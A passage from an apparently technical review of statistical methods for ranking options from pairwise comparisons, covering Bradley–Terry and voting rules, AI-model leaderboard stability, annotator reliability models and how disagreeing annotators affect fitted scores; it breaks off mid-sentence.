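On the chain A–B–C–D, ranking by win count wrongly puts C first, and ranking by win rate wrongly puts C above B. The Bradley–Terry model corrects both errors. If its fitted scores are right, we can use them to calculate the win rates that a complete schedule would have produced.

| Option | Win rate on the chain | Predicted win rate with every pair compared |
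|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 |

More answers on the same three pairs would not rescue the win rate, because half of B's comparisons would still be against A.

However, majority sorting and Kemeny also rank the chain correctly, without estimating any probabilities. A model can improve on them only when the majorities leave two options unordered. Suppose X beats H by 9 to 1, Y beats G by 9 to 1, and H beats G by 8 to 2. X and Y have the same win rate, and a Kemeny ranking can put either of them first. The Bradley–Terry model favours X at odds of 4 to 1, because X beat a stronger opponent. These odds are useful, but they depend on the assumption that score gaps add up, and the 95% interval for X's chance of beating Y runs from 13% to 99%.

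*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) measured how much an uneven schedule can distort win rates. Its own method scores each option by the long-run share of time that a random walker on the comparison graph spends there. At each step, the walker selects each opponent of the current option with probability $1/d$, where $d$ is the largest number of opponents that any option has. It moves to the selected opponent with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won, and otherwise stays put.

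On the chain, the walker is four times as likely to move from B to A as from A to B, so it ends up spending four times as long at A as at B. It spends 67% of its time at A, 17% at B, 11% at C and 5% at D, in exact proportion to the Bradley–Terry strengths. When the graph has loops, the two methods can give different scores, although both rank the four-option loop A, C, D, B.

Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 options from a Bradley–Terry model, with the strongest about ten times as strong as the weakest. Each option faced about 60 randomly chosen opponents, $k$ times each. They measured error by adding up the pairs ranked in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that differed more in strength, and averaged it over 20 runs. Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had about the same error, which shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The error from ranking by win rate levelled off above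 zero, however large $k$ became, because some options happened to face stronger opponents than others. Repeating the same comparisons can't correct this, and a rough calculation suggests that it typically moves a mid-ranked option by about 14 places.

This result is consistent with Shah and Wainwright's because the two random schedules differ. Shah and Wainwright draw afresh for every possible comparison, so as $r$ grows, each option meets all the others about equally often. Negahban and colleagues draw the pairs once and then repeat them. A developer who collects many judgements on a fixed random set of pairs should therefore fit a model instead of counting.

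Sports schedules can be far more uneven. In Negahban and colleagues' data on one-day international cricket in 2012, England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but England played 60 and Scotland only 15. With a prior to stabilise the scores, both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood ranked England first and Scotland seventh of 16 teams. The prior also affects the ranking. Two NASCAR drivers who had each entered only one of the season's 36 races came first and second under Rank Centrality without a prior, but 23rd and 24th under maximum likelihood with a penalty. Neither sport has a known true ranking, so we can't check which order is right.

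### Majorities and averages

Some disagreements between methods would remain even with unlimited data on every pair. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Copeland and Kemeny put A first because it wins a majority against both B and C. But B's Borda score is 0.70 and A's is 0.55, so with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the win count and the Bradley–Terry model put B first. The Bradley–Terry model does not fit these preferences, because the other two rates would require A to beat C more than 95% of the time under its formula.

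Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, study when such conflicts disappear. They define the optimal ranking as the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons in the long run, which in the example is A, B, C. They prove that Rank Centrality and a least-squares method converge to this ranking if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Borda and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood converge under a weaker "low-noise" condition, which essentially requires the majority winner of each pair to have the higher Borda score. A and B violate this condition in the example. They also introduce a method, based on a standard machine-learning classifier, that converges under a still more general condition.

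Rajkumar and Agarwal were surprised that maximum likelihood could find the right order in data that does not fit its model. The result for even schedules, where every pair carries equal weight, suggests why. On these schedules, maximum likelihood ranks options by their average chance of winning, as Borda does, so it gets the order right whenever Borda does.

The four-option loop produces a similar conflict. The Bradley–Terry order (A, C, D, B) contradicts 17 of the 40 answers, compared with 15 for either Kemeny ranking, because it reverses both 6–4 majorities instead of one. B comes last because it won only 8 of its 20 comparisons, the fewest of the four.

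Kemeny counts every contradicted answer the same, whereas the Bradley–Terry model maximises the probability of all the answers together, so an upset between closely matched options lowers that probability only slightly. The fitted scores give C only a 58% chance of beating B, so B's six wins out of ten are unremarkable even though C ranks higher.

Kemeny's rule also corresponds to a probability model in which every answer has the same chance of being wrong. At the best-fitting error rate of 37.5%, this model makes the 40 answers about twice as probable as the best Bradley–Terry fit does, but only about 3.5 times as probable as tossing a coin for each answer would. The data therefore hardly support any order.

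### Complete rankings under Mallows noise

Voting rules work best when every annotator ranks all the options and the rankings follow a Mallows model. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that no rule is then more likely than Kemeny to recover the central ranking, whatever the number of annotators. Each complete ranking includes every pair once, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings gives the Borda order, which can at best match Kemeny.

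Many simpler rules are nearly as good. Caragiannis and colleagues define a family of rules, including Copeland and Kemeny, that return the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form a complete ranking. With $m$ options, every rule in the family recovers the centre with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from a number of rankings proportional to $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$, and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

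The proof bounds the chance of error for one pair at a time. Each annotator orders a given pair correctly with probability at least $1/(1+\varphi)$, which is more than half, so the chance that the majority gets the pair wrong shrinks exponentially as annotators are added, while the number of pairs the majority must get right grows only with the square of $m$. For $\varphi=0.5$ and a 95% chance of success, a standard probability bound shows that 123 rankings are enough for 10 options, 208 for 100 and 291 for 1,000.

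Plurality, which ranks options by how often they come first, does much worse because weak options almost never come first. With 30 options and $\varphi=0.5$, Caragiannis and colleagues' lower bound implies that plurality needs more than 33 million rankings for even a 75% chance of recovering the order, while 135 are enough for the majority-based rules. They also prove that a number of rankings proportional to $m^2\ln(m/\varepsilon)$ is enough for Borda, but leave open whether fewer would do.

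These figures count rankings, which take a lot of work to produce. The 291 rankings of 1,000 options contain about 145 million pairwise judgements. Annotators don't rank a thousand AI responses, and if they compare only a small fraction of the pairs, most pairs have no majority for these rules to use.

### Leaderboards of AI models

Public leaderboards of AI models are a large current test of Bradley–Terry ranking. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The platform chooses the models and changes how often it samples each one as models arrive and retire, so the schedule of comparisons is uneven. Bradley–Terry scores should improve on win rates under such a schedule.

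Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few deleted votes would change the top-ranked language model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recomputed the scores. Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 above another. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have the most influence on the scores, as they do in training a reward model.

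The finding is less damaging than it sounds because the search looks for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, and it succeeds most easily when two models are almost tied. Suppose two models split 10,000 comparisons by 5,010 to 4,990. Deleting 21 of the leader's wins would reverse their order, but fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 85% of the time. No ranking method could order such a pair reliably, so it would be a mistake to publish either model as the winner.

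Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in professional basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The ranking from MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was sturdier. Changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and annotators explain the difference. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

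In a follow-up, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed to delete five of the same 57,477 votes, or reverse three. Both teams used approximate searches, so neither figure is necessarily the smallest possible. Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven data sets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average, though often still less than 1% of the votes.

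Models whose scores are far apart are much harder to reorder. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) uses about 1.8 million Arena votes to calculate how many forged votes a result can withstand. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo could withstand 345 forged votes, and the leads in some pairs with widely separated scores could withstand up to about 2,000. The method could not certify the order of the closest pairs.

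The order of a Bradley–Terry ranking can be fairly trustworthy even when the model's predicted odds are wrong. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a similar number of Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction roughly halved the error for related models on votes not used in fitting, but barely changed the leaderboard order. The error matters because developers probably care most about how a new version compares with the old one.

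### Choosing the next comparison

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of comparisons needed, by showing which one would be most informative. On the chain, the estimated gap between A and C has a variance of 1.04. If the fitted scores are roughly right, ten direct comparisons of A with C would reduce it to about 0.46, compared with 0.73 for ten comparisons of A with B and 0.83 for ten of B with C. Direct comparisons are therefore the best choice for a developer who wants to know whether A is better than C. For an accurate ranking of everything, Negahban and colleagues' analysis supports choosing pairs that keep the whole graph well connected.

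Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured the benefit of selecting comparisons for leaderboards. They chose a model, added the 12 comparisons that their method predicted would narrow its confidence interval the most, and refitted the scores. The interval narrowed by 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the data set, while 12 random comparisons narrowed it by at most 0.08%. The outcomes were simulated, with the higher-scoring model always winning.

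Much of this advantage probably comes from choosing pairs that include the model in question. In a leaderboard of 64 models, a random pair includes a given model only one time in 32, so most sets of 12 random comparisons would not include it. A rule modelled on Chatbot Arena's own, which already favours uncertain comparisons involving the target, came much closer to the new method, narrowing the interval by 0.54% on the data set where the new method narrowed it by 0.72%. The Arena's designers have published a rule of this type, but *Certified Corruption Budgets* notes that the rule in use when people cast the 1.8 million votes is not public.

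Choosing comparisons this way makes a statistical model more necessary. Close contests are usually the most informative, so the schedule tends to match each option with others of similar strength. Strong and weak options then both win about half their comparisons, so win rates no longer distinguish them. The Bradley–Terry model can still recover the order if enough comparisons connect the strong options to the weak ones.

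## Annotators who differ in care and skill

A developer who chooses the next pair to compare also has to choose who will compare it. The basic Bradley–Terry model can't be used to choose the annotator, because it assumes that every annotator has the same chance of preferring the worse option at a given score gap. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) points out that majority voting also treats annotators as equally reliable.

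These assumptions can fail even when a correct order exists, as with cities ranked by population. The next section covers the separate problem of annotators who disagree because they value different things.

### When half the annotators click at random

Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the other half click at random to finish sooner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled win probability as the average of the annotators' individual probabilities. For a true score gap $g$, that average is

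$$\bar p=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}+\frac12\cdot\frac12.$$

With a true gap of 2, the careful half prefer the better option 88% of the time, but the whole pool does so only 69% of the time, which looks like a gap of 0.80. With a true gap of 4, the careful half reach 98% and the pool 74%, which looks like a gap of 1.05. Doubling the true gap therefore raises the apparent gap by less than a third. The pool can never prefer the better option more than 75% of the time, which limits the apparent gap to 1.10.

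Score gaps therefore no longer add up. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, a model fitted to those two pairs estimates each gap as 0.80. It adds them and predicts that annotators will choose A over C 83% of the time, but the true pooled rate is 74%. Comparing A with C directly does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of answers on all three pairs, the best fit gives 65% for each neighbouring pair and 78% for A over C, while the true pooled rates are 69% and 74%.

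The order is still right in this example because the random clickers are spread evenly over the pairs. An uneven spread can change the order. Suppose X is 2 points above H and Y is 1.5 points above H. If half the people comparing X with H click at random but everyone comparing Y with H is careful, X appears to be only 0.80 points above H and is ranked below Y.

### Crowd-BT: a reliability for each annotator

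Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1. The annotator reports the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would produce with probability $\eta_k$, and otherwise reports its reverse:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\eta_k\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}+(1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

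A reliability of 1 gives the basic model. At 0.5, the annotator is equally likely to choose either option whatever their scores, so the annotator's answers have no effect on the fit. An annotator with a reliability of 0 always reports the reverse preference, perhaps because they misread the instructions. Their answers are as informative as a perfect annotator's once the model flips them.

The program has to estimate the scores and the reliabilities from the same data, so it takes turns:

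1. Set every reliability to 1 and fit the scores.
2. Hold the scores fixed and find the reliability that makes each annotator's answers most probable.
3. Refit the scores using these reliabilities, and repeat until nothing changes much.

Including annotator reliabilities in the model greatly reduces the influence of careless mistakes on easy pairs. Suppose A is 4 points ahead of B and an annotator prefers B. In the basic model, this answer pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If the annotator's reliability is 0.8, the pull falls to 0.05, because the answer is about 14 times as likely to be a false report as a genuine upset.

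Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated options and 100 simulated annotators of varying reliability. They drew 400 pairs at random and collected ten answers on each. The table shows the share of all pairs of options that each method ordered correctly.

| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
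| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most annotators are wrong more often than right, and a program that initially treats every annotator as reliable produces a nearly reversed ranking. Checking each annotator on five pairs with known answers prevented this. The simulation somewhat favours Crowd-BT because the simulated annotators made mistakes equally often on easy and hard pairs, which is close to the model's assumption.

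The gain was much smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 online workers which of two text passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents whose difficulty experts had already graded. With the best setting for each method, Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry did worst, at 67.0%. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that the basic model "performs badly" when workers vary in reliability, but a difference of 1.6 percentage points is weak support for that. The workers were generally good, and Crowd-BT rated about half of them perfect.

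Chen and colleagues also used the estimated reliabilities to choose which annotator to ask next. Their program sometimes gives an annotator a pair whose answer is already fairly certain, which reveals much more about the annotator than about the options. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labelling cost. The 90% figure overstates the gain, because a random order would get half the pairs right. The best accuracy was 69.8%, and 90% of that is about 63%, or roughly two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

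### A noise scale for each annotator

Another approach gives each annotator a different amount of noise. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020) return to Thurstone's idea that people compare momentary impressions of the options. They divide the random error in annotator $k$'s impressions by a number $\gamma_k$. With Gumbel errors, this gives

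$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

A large $\gamma_k$ means the annotator is discerning, 0 means they click at random, and a negative value means they reverse the order. If every annotator had the same $\gamma$ of 0.5, the pooled data would still fit the basic model perfectly, with all the scores halved. This noise causes misfit only when its level varies between annotators.

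The two repairs describe different kinds of bad annotator, as the chance of choosing the better option shows.

| True gap | Careful annotator | Noise scale, $\gamma=0.5$ | Crowd-BT, $\eta=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 75% |

The noise scale suits an annotator with limited skill, who struggles with close pairs but recognises an obvious difference. Crowd-BT suits an annotator who sometimes stops paying attention and then gets easy pairs wrong as often as hard ones. These two kinds of annotator are almost impossible to tell apart on hard pairs, so it is worth including some easy ones.

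Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators who each made about 150 comparisons among 20 options. Three annotators were accurate, and the other six were so noisy that they preferred the best option to the worst at most 56% of the time. Averaged over 100 trials, Bradley–Terry ordered about 91% of pairs correctly, while Crowd-BT and the noise-scale model each ordered about 97% correctly. When a third of the accurate annotators and a third of the noisy ones reversed their preferences, Bradley–Terry fell to 74% and the other two models stayed at 97%. When all nine annotators were equally accurate, the extra parameters in Crowd-BT and the noise-scale model made no difference to accuracy.

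They then asked 199 online workers to compare the populations of 15 countries, with 16 comparisons each. The correlations they report imply that Bradley–Terry put 13 of the 105 pairs in the wrong order, Crowd-BT 12 and the noise-scale model 11. On the reading data from Chen and colleagues, the noise-scale model was again only slightly ahead of Crowd-BT. A difference of one or two pairs in a single ranking could easily be luck, so neither experiment shows which of these two models is better for real annotators. One practical advantage of the noise scale is that it extends naturally to annotators who rank three or more options at once.

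Researchers have since applied the same formula to AI. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and workers' competence together, and report that their method withstands both random clickers and workers who deliberately answer wrongly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, use it for chatbot leaderboards and point out that reversing the sign of every score and every $\gamma$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit a ranking and its reverse equally well. They choose between the two by requiring the annotators' $\gamma$ values to add up to 1, on the assumption that most people answer responsibly. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the five known pairs showed which ranking was right.

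### Dawid–Skene: labels instead of comparisons

Many safety labels are categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", which have no score gaps. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is the standard way to model annotator errors in such labels. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label for each true category. The matrix can describe an annotator who recognises unsafe responses well but too often labels safe ones unsafe, which a single reliability value cannot do.

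*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in category $k$, and $\theta_m(z\mid k)$ is the probability that annotator $m$ gives the label $z$ to an item in that category, then

$$P(\text{true category}=k\mid\text{labels})\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_m\theta_m(z_m\mid k).$$

Suppose 30% of responses are unsafe. Two cautious annotators each flag 95% of unsafe responses but also 40% of safe ones, and a more discriminating third flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. If the cautious two call a response unsafe and the third calls it safe, a majority vote labels it unsafe. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.95² × 0.1 = 0.027 for unsafe and 0.7 × 0.4² × 0.95 = 0.106 for safe, so the response is safe with a probability of about 80%.

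The error rates are unknown at first, so this method also alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. It estimates the probability that each item belongs to each category, then recalculates the annotators' error rates using those probabilities as fractional labels. The response above would count as 0.8 of a safe response and 0.2 of an unsafe one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons of AI responses, with the two possible answers to each comparison as the categories. It explicitly assumes that every comparison has a true answer. This is a strong assumption for controversial and subjective topics, where, according to the paper, annotators disagree most.

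### How much the annotators' work must overlap

None of these methods can be used to estimate an annotator's reliability if their work has no connection to anyone else's. Suppose only one person ever compared X with Y, and preferred X seven times out of ten. This result would fit a careful annotator and a gap of 0.85, a noisy annotator with $\gamma=0.5$ and a gap of 1.69, or an inattentive one with $\eta=0.75$ and a gap of 2.20.

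Crowd-BT and the noise-scale model require annotators to judge some of the same options, but not the same pairs. Chen and colleagues tested this by distributing 4,000 simulated answers over 100 options and 100 annotators. With one answer on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for Bradley–Terry. With 20 answers on each of 200 pairs, the figures were 79.3% and 74.5%. The estimated reliabilities correlated with the true ones at about 0.95 or more in both cases. Collecting answers on new pairs therefore improved the ranking more than repeating judgements of old ones.

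Dawid–Skene has no scores to connect one item to another, so at least three annotators must label the same items. With two categories, two annotators can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies give only three independent values for estimating five unknowns (the share of unsafe items and two error rates for each annotator). Three annotators give seven independent values for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two AI classifiers, so it needed outside information. It started the estimates from 400 human labels and favoured error rates that made the classifiers accurate.

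Each annotator must also answer enough questions. The workers in the reading experiment averaged about 20 comparisons, and a random clicker would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so about 35 out of 600 random clickers would look reasonably competent. *am-ELO* leaves out annotators with few records until they have supplied more, although this could exclude many visitors to a public leaderboard.

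Reward-model data often contain only one judgement per prompt, so annotators' judgements overlap only through the features that responses share. If an annotator often prefers responses that the network scores low, the fit can give that annotator less weight. But those scores were partly learned from the same annotator's judgements, and a flexible enough network may fit the annotator's mistakes.

### Mistakes that annotators share

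Averaging removes errors only if they differ from person to person. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ annotators provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten annotators with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so no number of annotators can be worth more than 3.3. An interval that treats the ten as independent is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}$, which is nearly two.

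A simple example shows why the limit exists. Each annotator is right 70% of the time, both on the 30% of pairs where a shared influence, such as a confident tone, leads them all to the same answer and on the remaining pairs, where they answer independently. The correlation between any two annotators is 0.3. A majority of 11 fully independent annotators would be right 92% of the time, but the majority in this group of 11 is right only 86% of the time. With a thousand annotators, the majority would still be wrong on 9% of pairs, because the answer they share on 30% of pairs is wrong 30% of the time, however many people give it.

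Adding annotators doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share, but adding pairs can reduce the effect on the scores if those mistakes favour different options on different pairs. If the mistakes always favour the same kind of response, the scores stay biased however many pairs are added.

Reliability models can make this worse. Suppose three annotators always prefer the longer response and two judge quality correctly, and the longer response is also the better one in half the pairs. The three always agree, so the best-fitting ranking follows length. The two good annotators match that ranking only half the time, so Crowd-BT estimates their reliability at 0.5 and ignores their answers, as it would random clicking. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without expert answers could treat the answer to a pair as known if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. That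 rule would also accept any mistake that nearly all annotators make.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to annotators who work in groups, such as those with the same contractor. A thousand annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration, and they say that nobody has directly measured this correlation for people who compare chatbot responses. It is hard to measure because annotators also agree when they are all right. Separating that agreement from the correlation requires pairs whose correct answer is known from another source.

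### Changes within one annotator

A fixed reliability also assumes that an annotator's accuracy stays the same over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a data set in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another improved at the start, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these cases because the changes were clear, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

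If an annotator gave 120 perfect answers and then clicked at random 80 times, about 160 of the 200 answers would be right, and a model with one fixed reliability would estimate it at about 0.8. The model would then give the early answers too little weight and the late ones too much. Estimating reliability separately for each part of a session would fix this, but it needs more answers per person than most data sets contain. In their survey of training from human feedback, Liu and colleagues note that an annotator may also be dependable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, and they describe models that let the noise scale vary with the type of prompt.

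*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for fatigue in three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three people, and long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a change in the texts could have the same effect. Three labels in random order would produce an average run of 1.5 if they were equally common and 1.8 if their shares were 60%, 25% and 15%.

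Tired annotators may also favour one side of the screen. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) adds a term for this to a model of pairwise comparisons and distinguishes people who always choose the same side from those who do so occasionally when confused or tired. If the software places responses on the left or right at random, someone who always clicks left has the same effect on the scores as a random clicker. The habit is easy to detect if the software records the positions, since a random clicker would choose the left 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

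Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could push many annotators towards preferring responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of answers come from people in this state, and it raises their chance of preferring such a response by $\delta$, the pooled probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even preference becomes 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. Neither correlation between annotators nor collecting more answers under the same conditions changes this shift. Training the chatbot can then enlarge it. In their formula, if the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot has a strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 more than triples the odds of the favoured response.

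These numbers are hypothetical. The paper proposes a way to look for the effect but does not measure annotators. Most of the evidence it cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from people who compare responses. Its planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of a public chatbot to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. Testing the hypothesis itself would require controlled experiments or records that follow individual annotators over time, and companies rarely publish such records.

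## Annotators who disagree about what is better

The methods in the previous section assume a correct order exists, so they treat an annotator who often disagrees with it as unreliable. But people who judge AI responses may want different things, so someone can disagree with the majority without making a mistake.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a risky question, and 100 annotators compare a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer. Fifty-five rank the replies in that order, while the other 45 put the cautious answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last. If everyone judges all three pairs, Crowd-BT's best fit uses the first group's ranking and gives each member of the second group a reliability of one third, which is worse than choosing at random. The basic Bradley–Terry model weights everyone's answers equally and produces a different order.

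### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

On an even schedule, as we saw earlier, Bradley–Terry scores give the same order as win counts, which is also the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that covers annotators who disagree. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer option $i$ to option $j$, and let $\sigma$ be the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a score gap, as before. With $m$ options and unlimited answers, the condition that expected wins equal observed wins becomes

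$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}=(m-1)B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the Borda score of option $i$. Now add $\sigma(0)=1/2$ to both sides, as if each option had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(s_i)$, where

$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma(t-s_j).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every option and always increases with $t$, so an option with a higher Borda score also has a higher Bradley–Terry score, and vice versa.

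The proof does not depend on where the shares $P_{ij}$ come from. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on expected wins back to Zermelo, but Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. If the best-fitting scores are finite, the result also holds for a population split into camps, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

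The table applies the theorem to the three replies.

| Reply | Preferred to refusal | Preferred to cautious answer | Preferred to full answer | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Cautious answer | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.68 |
| Full answer | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.84 |

A majority of annotators prefer the refusal in both of its comparisons, yet the model ranks the cautious answer first. It also predicts that 63% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to the refusal, when only 45% do.

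### Is the compromise the right winner?

A good argument for the cautious answer is that every annotator ranks it first or second, while 45 of the 100 rank the refusal last. Its average rank is 1.55, compared with 1.90 for the refusal. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones that a narrow majority supports. A developer who has to give everyone the same chatbot might want a rule that does this.

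Siththaranjan and colleagues model an option's value to an annotator as its average value plus a random difference. They show that if these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every option (with a mild condition on its shape), the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average value. Bradley–Terry can then sensibly summarize the preferences of people who disagree.

One objection to this result is that the refusal loses even though 55 people prefer it to both alternatives. It loses because those 55 also prefer the cautious answer to the full one, which raises the cautious answer's score. If the developer had never sampled the full answer, the refusal would have won by 55 to 45.

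This gives the first group, who care most about safety, a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out this weakness of Borda. If 36 of the 55 falsely claimed to prefer the full answer, the riskiest reply, to the cautious one, the cautious answer's Borda score would fall to 0.545 and the refusal would win.

The compromise can also have a lower average value. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one option is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. A second option is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and a third is worth 2 for everyone. The first option has the highest average, at 6 compared with 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But Bradley–Terry ranks the second option first, because its Borda score is 0.65 and the first option's is 0.60. Halpern and colleagues cite critics who object that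 Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones in this way.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model changes the winner. The vote rounds each share to 1 or 0, so an option's Borda score becomes the fraction of other options it beats by majority, which gives the same order as the Copeland rule. The refusal now scores 1, the cautious answer 0.5 and the full answer 0. In this example, the vote decides which group gets its preferred reply, though developers may think of it as removing noise.

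### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but is not given to the model fitted to those answers. In the example, the hidden context is the annotator's group, but it could also be the instructions they received or the day of the week.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford to study. The comparisons record that a minority wanted the information, but not how much it mattered to them.

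When annotators disagree, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, the first of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average value is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between the options. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same ranking for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one of them. A third population, in which everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, would also split 50–50.

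Ordinary regression would recover each option's average value if annotators rated the options on a common scale, but people assign such numbers inconsistently. Average value is also not the only reasonable goal, since it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh many with mild ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

People choose more consistently when they care more, so the randomness in their choices gives some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this information helps. They assume that annotator $k$ gives each option a value $u_k$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_k(i)-u_k(j)))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value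 the method achieves.

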